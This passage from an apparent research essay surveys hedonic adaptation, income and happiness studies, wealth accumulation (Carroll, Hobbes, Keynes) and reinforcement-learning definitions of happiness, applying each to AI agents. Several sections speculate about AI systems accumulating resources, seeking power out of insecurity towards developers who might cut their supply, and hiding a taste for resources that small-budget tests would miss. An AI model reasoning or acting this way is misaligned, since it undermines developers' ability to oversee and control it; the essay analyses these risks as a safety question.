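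The German results don't show whether the gain disappears because people's targets rise or because the feeling fades. The losses of 44% and 65% are roughly what would be expected from van Praag's drift of 50–60%, so rising targets could account for most of the loss, but the estimates are too rough to rule out that the feeling also fades.

Di Tella and colleagues also measured the prestige of people's jobs on a standard scale from 1 to 90. The benefit of moving to a more prestigious job did not fade over four years and may even have grown. Perhaps people adapt to what they have but not to their rank. But prestigious jobs may also be more interesting, which could explain the result too.

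### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the Second World War, even though incomes had risen a great deal. Researchers have since reported the same pattern in other countries, and it is now known as the Easterlin paradox. Rising aspirations may explain it, because if everyone's idea of enough grows with the economy, growth makes the average person no happier.

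Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox itself in 2008, with data from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, and that a given difference in income went with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as within them. Satisfaction had also risen with growth in much of Europe and, once they allowed for changes in the survey's wording, in Japan, but not in the United States. Easterlin and his colleagues answered that income and happiness rise and fall together over a few years, as in a recession and recovery, but that their long-run trends are unrelated.

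The dispute has lasted partly because the effects are so small. If the long-run German estimate of 0.08 is right, doubling GDP per person should add about 0.06 points to average life satisfaction. Changes in a survey's wording or in who answers it can easily hide a shift that small. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, Di Tella and Macculloch find that growth brought no lasting gain in happiness to the richer half of European nations, but that adaptation there may take more than five years, so even a temporary benefit could last quite a while.

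In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day mood improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed Americans to rate how they felt at that moment, usually three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income to well beyond $200,000, so a given percentage increase in income went with the same gain in happiness for rich and poor.

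Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20% of people. Among the happiest, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most well-off people gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey could detect a fall in misery but not a further rise in happiness.

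Even the remaining plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a plateau did not fit clearly better than a straight line.

So there is little sign of an income at which more money stops going with more happiness. This is compatible with preference drift, because a person whose target rises by half as much as their income, in percentage terms, still gets further ahead of that target with every rise. It is some evidence against the idea that human wants for money are satiable. But the relationship is weak, with people on $250,000 scoring only about five points higher, out of 100, than people on $15,000. The data also compare different people, so they can't establish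 what a pay rise would do for any one of them.

### One's own past and other people

Getting used to one's own income and comparing it with other people's both raise the standard by which a person judges it, but they have different effects. Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, put both into one equation. It extends Frederick and Loewenstein's rule for the adaptation level L, which moves towards a person's income X at speed a:

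next L = a × [(1 − w) × X + w × Q] + (1 − a) × current L.

Q is the income of the people someone compares themselves with, and w is the weight they give that comparison. If incomes stop changing, L settles at the amount in square brackets, and the gap X − L settles at w × (X − Q). Suppose everyone starts with an income of 10, and some incomes rise to 20. The table gives the gap that remains once people have adapted.

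| Whose income rises | Own past only (w = 0) | Own past and others equally (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Only this person's | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone's | 0 | 0 |
| Only other people's | 0 | −5 |

With w = 0, nobody stays ahead for long, so the rich should end up no happier than the poor. With w = ½, a person who is richer than their neighbours stays happier, but growth that reaches everyone has no lasting effect on happiness, a combination known as the Easterlin paradox. Adaptation to one's own past income can't produce the result in the last row, because that person's income hasn't changed.

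Dignum and colleagues simulated a society of 500 people with about ten contacts each, and cut the incomes of half of them at once. When people didn't compare themselves with their contacts, those who lost income returned to their old level of wellbeing. When they did, most of those who lost income stayed below that level, and many who had lost nothing ended up above theirs because their contacts had become poorer. When people compared themselves with their richer contacts, average wellbeing declined even as incomes grew. The simulation shows that adaptation and comparison together can produce the paradox, but not that they do so in real societies, because its designers built both mechanisms in.

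Surveys suggest that income rank matters to people. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, which covers 109 nations, finds that the gap in life evaluation between the bottom and the top of a country's income ranking is about twice the gap between being unemployed and working full-time. But other people's success can also be encouraging. *Within-group psychosocial correlates of global happiness among rural-origin urban and town residents* cites Russian data in which people were more satisfied when others like them earned more, apparently because they took it as a sign of their own prospects. The economist Albert Hirschman called this the tunnel effect, after drivers in a traffic jam who take heart when the next lane starts to move.

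An artificial agent whose target rises with its past gains needs a rule for evaluating new outcomes against a record of those gains. This record can be a single number, such as L in the equation above, which the agent updates each period.

An agent can compare itself with others without having a past. It needs only to know what they get and to have a rule that gives this some weight. A language model with fixed weights and no memory could learn what others get in its first session if someone told it that another system had received ten times as much computing power. Its developers could keep every promise and still find it dissatisfied. They could try to keep such information from it, but this would be difficult if it worked alongside other agents or read the news. Giving all their agents the same amount would remove the gap only if the agent compared itself with those agents, and it might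 compare itself with another company's models or with the people it works for.

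## Why people keep accumulating wealth after their needs are met

People with a sufficient income may still want more because their aspirations rise. They may also keep earning out of habit, to guard against bad luck, to leave money to their children, to outdo their neighbours or because they like being rich. Most of these motives don't depend on satisfaction fading, so an AI system that never adapted to anything could still have some of them.

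### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

It is hard to show that anyone saves too much, because they may find a use for the money later. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that ruled out later use. Each participant listened to pleasant piano music for five minutes and could press a button that interrupted it with a short, unpleasant noise like wood being sawn. Pressing the button stood in for work. "High earners" earned a chocolate for every 20 presses and "low earners" for every 120. Participants then had five minutes to eat what they had earned, and they knew from the start that they could not take leftovers home.

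In an experiment described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), high earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates but ate only 4.3. Low earners earned 2.5. The researchers also described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The answer was about four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

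Earning four chocolates took 80 presses at the high rate and 480 at the low rate. If people had been working towards a target of four, the high earners would have stopped after about 80 presses. The averages imply that high earners pressed about 215 times and low earners about 300. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people tend to work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, which they call mindless accumulation.

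The high earners might have wanted a few spare chocolates in case they got hungry. In another experiment, participants earned jokes and had to read all of them within three minutes, so extra jokes made the experience worse. The best number was 6.6 jokes. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those asked beforehand to think about how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier at the end.

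A third experiment tested whether people also press the button because sitting still is dull. Participants earned a chocolate for every ten presses, and some were told when they reached 12 chocolates that they could earn no more but could keep pressing. People with this cap listened to less noise and more music, so they had evidently not been pressing for fun. They also rated themselves as happier. Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises research, reports that people earned an average of about 9 chocolates with the cap and 15 without it, and that both groups ate about 7.

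Adaptation probably doesn't explain this, because the participants had no earlier fortune to get used to and kept earning before they had eaten anything. They seem to have lacked a rule for stopping. The researchers suggest that the habit may date from times when people could rarely gather more than they needed. Hsee does not claim that the results apply directly to real life, and people may think harder about when to stop if earning takes years of work instead of a few minutes of noise.

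An artificial agent could acquire a similar habit if its training rewarded it for collecting things and never for stopping. It would not get tired, so it might go on much longer than a person. But this is probably the easiest kind of accumulation to prevent. Developers could cap what the agent collects or have it work out how much it needs before it starts. If it collects only out of habit, it has little reason to resist the cap.

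### What millionaires gain from more money

Earning a real fortune takes far more effort than earning chocolates, and people with larger fortunes are only slightly happier. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, used two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries, which a research company had carried out for a large financial institution. The first asked 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million how satisfied they were with their lives. The second asked 2,026 people with at least $1 million how happy they were.

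| Wealth, first survey | Satisfaction (1–7) | Wealth, second survey | Happiness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5–2.9 million | 5.79 | $1–1.9 million | 7.81 |
| $3–7.9 million | 5.81 | $2–4.9 million | 7.87 |
| $8–14.9 million | 5.97 | $5–9.9 million | 7.72 |
| $15 million or more | 5.84 | $10 million or more | 8.03 |

After allowing for age, country and other characteristics, the researchers found a clear advantage over the least wealthy group only at $8–14.9 million in the first survey and above $10 million in the second. The advantage was about 0.15 standard deviations in both surveys.

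People who had earned their money were slightly happier than people who had inherited it or married into it. Those whose sources of wealth were all earned averaged 5.88 for satisfaction in the first survey and 7.89 for happiness in the second, compared with 5.66 and 7.66 for those whose sources were all unearned. Earning a fortune may be satisfying in itself, but happier people may also be better at earning one. The surveys also did not ask how much of a person's wealth came from each source they named.

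Millionaires differ little from one another in satisfaction, but they are considerably more satisfied than people on ordinary incomes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Killingsworth later compared these millionaires and an older sample from the Forbes list of the richest Americans with the employed Americans from his earlier research. Robb Report says average satisfaction was between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 in the wealthy groups and 4.6 among people earning about $100,000 a year. These figures come from separate surveys of different populations, which could account for part of the gap.

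The second survey also asked people who rated their happiness below 10 how much more wealth would make them one point happier. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was that no increase would. Another 22.3% said they would need twice as much, and 18.4% said 50% more. The answers were similar at every level of wealth, so people with $10 million were about as likely as people with $1 million to say they needed to double their wealth.

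We would expect this pattern if people's targets rose in full proportion to their wealth, but also if their standards never moved and each doubling of wealth added the same amount of happiness. The survey offered only percentage increases and multiples as answers, which may also have encouraged the pattern. And as Donnelly and colleagues point out, "no increase" could mean either that a person was content with their wealth or that no realistic sum would help.

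### Precaution, heirs and wealth for its own sake

Economists usually assume that people save to spend later, especially in old age. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that this cannot explain the fortunes of the richest Americans. He simulated households that were very patient and worried about losing income. Even they accumulated far less, relative to their incomes, than the richest 1% of real households did.

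The simulated households were also spending their savings quickly by the age of 80, whereas the richest real households did not noticeably run theirs down. The richest households also put little of their wealth into annuities, which pay an income until death and are the obvious purchase for anyone who only wants to spend the money. If homes are counted as a kind of annuity, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, compared with 10% among the richest 1%. Carroll concedes that a small chance of an enormous medical bill would be a good reason to keep money easy to access.

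Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, also found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share, but they give precaution a larger role than Carroll does. They attribute the difference to precaution and the wish to leave an inheritance. The disagreement may arise partly because they compared income groups, while Carroll's case rests on the very top of the distribution. Fear of a medical bill could explain why a surgeon saves more than a teacher without explaining why someone accumulates a billion dollars.

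Saving as a precaution does not depend on hedonic adaptation, and an artificial agent that expected interruptions in its computing power could save for the same reason. But ordinary precaution gives no reason to save more once the reserve covers the worst plausible loss.

The evidence that rich people save mainly to leave an inheritance is weak. In a 1992 survey of American households, only 2% of the richest 1% called it their most important reason for saving, and only 4% put it among their top five. In a three-hour focus group about saving, none of the eight wealthy participants mentioned it. Carroll also looked at wealthy old people without children, who should be spending freely if people save for their children. In surveys, essentially none of them said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with 23% of wealthy old people with children, although some of that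 spending may have been gifts to the children. The childless group was small, but tax records also show that among people who left taxable estates in 1982, those without children were on average as rich as those with children.

An artificial agent could care what happens to copies of itself or to later versions, much as a parent cares about a child. Neither concern would require hedonic adaptation. How much the agent wanted would depend on how many successors it cared about and how much it thought each needed.

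Carroll's own explanation is that rich people value wealth itself, or something that comes with it. Let w be a person's lifetime wealth and c the part they spend, which leaves w − c. In his worked example, the person chooses c to maximise

−1/c + log(w − c + 1).

The first term is the benefit of spending. It rises steeply at first but can never exceed 0, so spending eventually adds almost nothing. The second term is the benefit of wealth left over, which grows slowly but without limit. The best choice makes the last dollar equally valuable in both uses, so that 1/c² = 1/(w − c + 1), which gives

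c = (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 + w)))/2,

or all of w if this formula gives more than the person has.

| Lifetime wealth (w) | Spent (c) | Left over | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The person has the same preferences in every row. They save a larger share as they get richer because spending loses its appeal faster than wealth does, so even a mild taste for wealth eventually outweighs the desire to spend more. Carroll gives the example of Bill Gates. Press reports at the time put his fortune at $40 billion. At a 10% return, he would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that leave no lasting asset to avoid getting richer.

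No adaptation is involved here either. An AI system could have similar preferences, like the agent in the first section with a slight taste for more resources, and these preferences would be hard to detect. A person with w = 1 or less spends everything and looks like someone with no interest in wealth. If developers tested an AI system only with small budgets, it might likewise spend everything on its tasks and start to accumulate resources only when it had much more.

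Rich people describe their motives in different ways. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". Others wanted power or planned to give their fortunes away. Carroll argues that economists can represent all these motives with the same equation, because each gives a person a use for wealth they do not spend on themselves. But the differences would matter to anyone trying to satisfy an AI system. A system that wanted a high score might accept a number that took no effort to provide, while one that wanted resources to cure diseases might need enormous computing power.

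### Hobbes on security

Some of the rich men Carroll cites were concerned with keeping what they had. Cornelius Vanderbilt, the nineteenth-century railway owner, warned that giving away surplus money meant giving away control. Thomas Hobbes had already turned this concern into a general theory in *Leviathan* (1651).

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death. He says people seek more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. The cause is not always a hope of greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power.

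Chapter 13 explains why they cannot be sure. People are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. They therefore have similar hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want the same thing they become enemies. Anyone with good land has to expect others to come and take it. The most reasonable defence is to strike first and keep overpowering others until nobody left could pose a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest and take more than their safety requires. Those who would happily live "at ease within modest bounds" must then expand too, because they could not survive long by defence alone.

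The agent from the first section needs 10 units and has no other use for more. Suppose its chance of keeping what it holds is x/(x + R), where x is its holdings and R is the strength of its rivals. If R is 10, the agent has a 50% chance of keeping its holdings with 10 units, a 90% chance with 90 and a 99% chance with 990. More units always make it safer, so it has a reason to keep accumulating even though 10 fully satisfy it and its target never moves. If its rivals double their strength, an agent with 90 units needs another 90 to be as safe as before. Two such agents could keep matching each other's gains for ever, and neither would have more than a 50% chance of keeping its holdings.

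Insecurity also makes the agent more willing to gamble. When its 10 units were safe, it rejected any bid for power that might fail. Now it has only an even chance of keeping them, and a successful bid for 990 would make it 99% safe. The bid is worth making if its chance of success is above about 50.5%.

People can have this reason to accumulate even if their satisfaction does not fade and their aspirations do not rise. It does not require memory either. A language model with fixed weights could conclude within a single session, as Hobbes did, that it needs more to secure what it already has, if it cared about its future supply and read that its developers might cut that supply off. Making its contentment permanent would not remove this motive, because a better situation gives it more to lose.

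But taking power alarms other people, so a modest agent may be safer than an ambitious one, and the formula above leaves this out. Hobbes also assumes that people are roughly equal in power. An AI system much weaker than its developers would have little chance of making itself safe by force, and one much stronger than everyone else would have fewer rivals to fear. His argument applies best between these extremes, or where several AI systems of similar strength compete.

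Hobbes's remedy is a "common power" strong enough to keep everyone in awe. If a reliable authority guaranteed the agent's 10 units, holding more would not make it safer and it would have no reason to gamble. For an AI system, such a guarantee would have to bind its developers, since they are most able to cut off its supply.

Hobbes describes happiness as a continual progress from one desire to the next, and observes that kings who have secured their power go on to want fame, pleasure or admiration. Guaranteed security would address the fear of loss but leave these desires in place.

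### Keynes on needs that depend on other people

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever anyone else has, and he expected growth to satisfy these before long. Relative needs come from wanting to be superior to other people. Keynes thought these might be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

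Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that a fifteen-hour week might then be enough. Between 1950 and 2012, American output per hour rose more than fourfold, but the average working year fell only about 9%, from 1,963 hours to 1,790.

A survey of 31 Chinese cities, described in *Hedonomics* (Tu and Hsee, 2018), gives some support to the distinction. Researchers telephoned people in winter and asked how warm their rooms were, how much their jewellery was worth and how happy they were with each. Within a city, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with it. People in cities with warmer rooms on average were also happier with the temperature, but people in cities with more valuable jewellery on average were no happier with theirs. Heating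 every home would therefore make people happier, but giving everyone better jewellery probably would not.

A relative need, such as the need to have more than others, does not depend on adaptation, like the income comparisons in the previous section, and an artificial agent could have one. Each person's need has a limit, since someone who is comfortably ahead needs no more, but no total amount of wealth can put everyone ahead.

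Keynes also described people who value money as a possession rather than a means of enjoying life, and people so concerned with the distant future that they never enjoy the present. He illustrated this with a scene from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A professor owes his tailor £2,000 and offers to double the sum if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year before, and the professor is confident he will never have to pay. Waiting looks sensible each time, but the tailor never gets any money. A very patient artificial agent could make the same mistake, since it might not expect to die. It would accumulate wealth indefinitely without being dissatisfied with what it had.

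Keynes also thought habit would slow the change. People had trained themselves to strive for so long that most would need some work to be content, and he proposed three-hour shifts partly to satisfy that need. Someone who works for this reason may end up richer without having wanted the money.

### People who stop

Not everyone keeps accumulating wealth. The Swedish lottery winners cut their working hours, and Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which people who received large inheritances became less likely to work. In their second survey of millionaires, 30% had retired, although the average age was only 54. The retired millionaires were happier than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for age and wealth.

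As a younger man, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie promised himself that he would retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, but he kept working after he reached it. He later gave away more than 90% of his fortune. His gifts show that a person can stop holding on to money after decades of accumulating it, but not that Carnegie had run out of uses for it, since a philanthropist can always fund another library.

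In *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, Smeets, Whillans and colleagues compared wealthy Dutch people with the general population and found that both groups spent the same amount of time working. The wealthy could presumably have afforded to work less, but some may have liked their jobs, so we can't tell from their hours alone whether they wanted more money.

How people came by their money may explain some of the difference. People who build a fortune are disproportionately those who kept going after they had enough, since those who stopped never became so rich. Heirs and lottery winners were not selected in this way, and researchers have found that people in these groups work less. If training rewards an AI system for acquiring ever more, the system may resemble a company founder more than a lottery winner. Lottery winners' behaviour would then be a poor guide to what the system would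 do once it had enough.

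## Learning agents that register only what is better than expected

A learning agent gets used to a steady reward by learning to predict it. Suppose a reinforcement-learning program receives a reward of 1 at every step, initially predicts 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Its prediction errors are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, falling below 0.1 after 22 updates. If satisfaction is prediction error, the program now has very little, even though its reward never changed.

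Now let the reward double after 50 steps and go back to 1 after 100.

| Step | Reward | Expectation beforehand | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.902 | 0.098 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 73 | 2 | 1.901 | 0.099 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.995 | −0.995 |
| 123 | 1 | 1.098 | −0.098 |

A reward of 1 is better than expected at step 1 and worse than expected at step 101. Over the whole period, the temporary increase adds no net satisfaction. At this learning rate, each error is ten times the change it makes to the expectation, so the errors over any period add up to ten times the total change in expectation. Doubling the reward raises the expectation by about 1, which adds about 10 units of satisfaction, and the return to the normal reward takes those 10 units away.

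The expectation follows the same equation as Frederick and Loewenstein's adaptation level. Learning gives it a reason to move, because a program that kept expecting 0 would be wrong at every step. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, treats joy as positive prediction error and distress as negative. In his theory, someone who had fully learned to live in a world full of rewards would be very comfortable but feel less and less joy. He suggests that adults have weaker emotions than children partly because they have less left to learn. He does not think machines with such prediction errors feel anything.

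### Surprise and people's moods

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested how closely people's moods follow prediction errors in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people each make 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and asked them after every two or three choices how happy they were at that moment. The participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

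The model that best explained the ratings was

happiness = w₀ + fading sum of (w₁ × sure amount + w₂ × expected value of gamble + w₃ × prediction error).

"Fading" means recent events count for more. For the average participant, a pound won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound just won. The weight on prediction error, w₃, was larger than the weight on expected value, w₂. Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2.

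But surprise was only part of the model, because w₁ and w₂ were also positive. People's mood improved when they took a sure amount, which held no surprise, and when they chose a gamble with good prospects, even if they never learned the result. Taken literally, the model implies that a steady income would keep people somewhat happier for as long as it lasted. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would eventually adjust their expectations to a lasting change in income, as the hedonic treadmill predicts. Their experiment could not show this, because the range of gambles stayed the same.

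The basic result has held up well. Rutledge's team found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task with four groups totalling 1,142 people, including one of psychiatric patients. Prediction error had more weight than expected value in every group.

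Mood may depend mainly on surprises that teach people something. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. Participants could see the prize for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn which car was more likely to win. Their happiness depended much more on how surprising their car's win or loss was than on the size of the prize. A simple tally of recent wins and losses explained their moods nearly as well, so the experiment is only modest evidence that expectations mattered. It is better evidence that feelings and choices can depend on different things, because participants did consider prize size when they bet.

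### Happiness as temporal-difference error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set aside the question of consciousness and asked which quantity in a learning program best matches what people mean by happiness. Reward is the obvious candidate, but adding 100 to every reward would make the program appear much happier without changing which actions are best. They propose the temporal-difference error instead:

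happiness = r + γ × V̂(after) − V̂(before).

Here r is the reward just received and V̂ is the agent's estimate of all its future reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This fuller form of prediction error includes changes in what the agent expects later.

Daswani and Leike divide happiness into "payout", the difference between the reward and what the agent expected, and "good news", the change in its prospects. In their example, a woman on a budget flight gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is slightly positive and the news is terrible, so she is unhappy overall.

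Either part can be positive because the agent was lucky or because it had been too pessimistic. An agent that knows its world perfectly can no longer be too pessimistic, and good and bad luck cancel out on average, so its expected happiness is zero. If the world is also deterministic, there is no luck, and happiness is exactly zero at every step. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 learns that its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Its happiness is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and it would also settle at zero if the reward were 1,000.

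In this theory, low expectations can keep an agent from becoming happy, whereas Brickman and Campbell thought that low standards would make people happier. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay where it is and receive nothing, or lose 1 to reach a place where it can gain 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never goes there, so its happiness stays at zero. A more optimistic agent is unhappy for one step and then happy until it gets used to the new place. If it never updated its estimates, its happiness there would never fade. Adaptation of this kind therefore depends on continued learning. If an AI system's expectations stayed fixed after release, the same reward would differ from them by the same amount every time.

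Some programs learn the value of the best course of action while following a different one. Their average happiness is never above zero, and however much they learn, it stays below zero as long as the course they follow is worse than the best one. An agent that knew how well it could do without its developers' restrictions might be in this position.

To test the definition, Daswani and Leike used ratings from 17,658 players of Rutledge's phone game. For each person, they calculated the correlation between predicted and reported happiness. The average was 0.56 for their definition and 0.60 for Rutledge's model. A model in which happiness is just recent reward scored 0.59, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer surprise to reward. Daswani and Leike call it inconclusive. The average gamble had an expected value close to zero, so a good result and a surprisingly good result were nearly the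 same thing. Their definition was also at a disadvantage because Rutledge's model used weights estimated from people's ratings. When they allowed for people's tendency to feel losses more than gains, the definition's score rose to 0.60.

Rutledge's model also depends on more than surprise. According to Daswani and Leike, its weights were 0.35 for expected value and 0.80 for prediction error, so a gamble that pays exactly what a person expected has about 44% of the effect of an equal gain that was a complete surprise. Under Daswani and Leike's definition, it has no effect. The lasting fall in life satisfaction after disability also counts against a definition under which all happiness fades to zero, although that definition might still describe momentary mood.

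### Why most agents don't act on fading surprise

A standard reinforcement-learning agent keeps choosing the same actions after their rewards stop being surprising, just as the program in the first section kept choosing 10 over 4. It chooses actions by their estimated value and uses prediction errors only to correct those estimates.

Engineers sometimes give agents an adapting baseline on purpose. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) had agents keep a running average of their rewards and subtract it from each new one. In their simplest example, an agent moves around a loop of three states, A, B and C, and receives 3 whenever it goes from A to B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value comes from the average reward, which is the same everywhere and so doesn't help the agent choose between states. Subtracting the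 average from each reward reduces the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which makes the differences between states much easier to learn.

Agents with this baseline learned faster, and adding a constant to every reward did not affect them. Methods for training language models often use baselines for similar reasons. Like an adaptation level, the baseline rises as the agent's rewards rise, but this does not make the agent want more.

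Daswani and Leike write that an agent that tries to maximise prediction error itself "is no longer a reinforcement learner". It could cheat by setting its expectations below the worst possible outcome, so that every outcome would be better than expected. But it would then have no useful estimates to guide its actions. Designers can also include expectations in the reward itself, as researchers have done with simulated foragers.

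### An agent that chooses its goals for their surprise

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes an agent that uses expected prediction error to choose its own goals. Designers normally decide what a learning program should pursue, but people invent their own goals, some of them very strange. Gershman cites a man who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs. He wants artificial agents to set their own goals too, master many different ones and move on quickly from each.

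Suppose the agent can choose any state of its world as a goal, and receives a reward of 1 when it gets there. If it chose goals by their value, it would keep picking the nearest one it could reach. Having solved a maze, it would stay at the exit or walk the same path again and again. Gershman's agent instead chooses the goal with the largest expected sum of future prediction errors, which he calls U. Written out, the sum is

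(r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + γ²(r₂ + γV̂₃ − V̂₂) + …

Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the total discounted reward minus V̂₀, the estimate at the start. On average,

U = V − V̂,

where V is the reward the agent will really get from pursuing the goal and V̂ is what it has learned to expect. (The calculation assumes that the estimates change slowly or not at all while the agent adds up the errors.) When the agent has mastered a goal, V̂ equals V and U is 0. The goal is still worth as much as ever, but the agent has no reason to choose it again. Gershman calls this quenching.

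While the agent is pursuing one goal, subtracting V̂ doesn't change what it does, because the same number comes off every available action. It heads for the maze's exit as efficiently as a standard agent would. When it chooses between goals, the subtraction does affect its choice, because each goal has its own V̂ and the agent subtracts most from the goals it knows best.

Gershman also considers a mixture of value and surprise, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

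αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂.

At α = 0 the agent responds only to surprise, and at α = 1 only to value. The table gives invented scores for three mazes.

| Goal | V | V̂ | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered maze | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| New maze within reach | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Maze it can hardly ever solve | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

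At α = 1 the agent stays with the maze it has mastered. At α = 0 it leaves for the new maze, and after mastering that too, it turns to the maze it can hardly ever solve, because the other two now score 0. At α = 0.2 it also tries the new maze, but once it has mastered it, that maze's score falls to 0.12 and the agent returns to the first, which still scores 0.18. So even a small weight on value lets the agent settle on a mastered goal when there are no more surprises, although a promising new goal would draw it away again. With these numbers, the agent leaves the first maze for the new one whenever α is below 0.625.

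Gershman cites hedonic adaptation in people as support for his theory. But prediction errors fade in a standard agent too, so fading pleasure alone cannot show which kind of agent people resemble. People's choices are more informative. He also cites studies in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the total was lower, and others in which they preferred tasks they were getting better at. Both preferences would make sense if people value surprise or progress for its own sake, but they may have other reasons, such as wanting a skill that will be useful later.

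Gershman says his proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that the agent can't observe V directly. If it knew V, it could use V as its estimate, and U would be 0. So it needs a separate way to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects.

### Working systems that seek surprise

Some existing programs look for prediction errors, but usually only while they explore. *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025) presents an agent that remembers the latest prediction error for each action. When it explores, it favours actions that recently turned out better than expected. This preference fades as its estimates improve, and the agent moves on to other actions. When it is not exploring, it picks the action with the highest estimated value.

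On a simulated slot machine with ten arms, this agent's average reward reached 7.2, compared with 6.5 for an agent that explored at random. In that test, the share of steps spent exploring fell from 50% to 1%. The agent therefore searched for surprise mostly early in training and ended up sticking with whichever arm gave the highest reward.

*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) describes a stricter separation, in which an agent uses one set of rules to maximise ordinary reward and another to find large prediction errors, whether outcomes are better or worse than expected. Gershman prefers to count only good surprises, because an agent that also seeks bad ones may spend a lot of time in unpleasant situations.

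The system in *Tracking Emotions* (2020) comes closer to changing its goals as Gershman's agent would. It practises movements aimed at different goals, records its errors in predicting the results, and picks the goal for which those errors are falling fastest. Once it has mastered a goal, the errors stop falling and it turns to another. Because the errors concern the results of its movements and not its reward, the system seeks to improve its predictions, which is a narrower aim than that of Gershman's agent.

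An agent like Gershman's would be hard to keep contented with a fixed supply of anything. If its developers gave it everything it needed for its current goal, it would master that goal sooner and move on. The next goal need not be larger or more dangerous, and developers might be able to keep the agent occupied with an endless supply of harmless puzzles. But taking control of more resources would also be a goal it had never achieved, so it would not have learned to expect much from it. If the agent predicted that it would probably succeed, that goal could score higher than another puzzle.

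## Simulated foragers given expectations and aspiration levels

Gershman's agent looks for new goals because its designer made surprise part of the rule for choosing them. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether a designer who cared only about results would build an agent that is hard to satisfy. They simulated agents looking for food and searched for the reward function that made the agents most successful. In most of their tests, the best one was based on comparing what the agent got with an expectation or an aspiration level. Developers also select AI systems for performance, so training might produce systems that are hard to satisfy without anyone intending it.

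### Choosing a reward by its results

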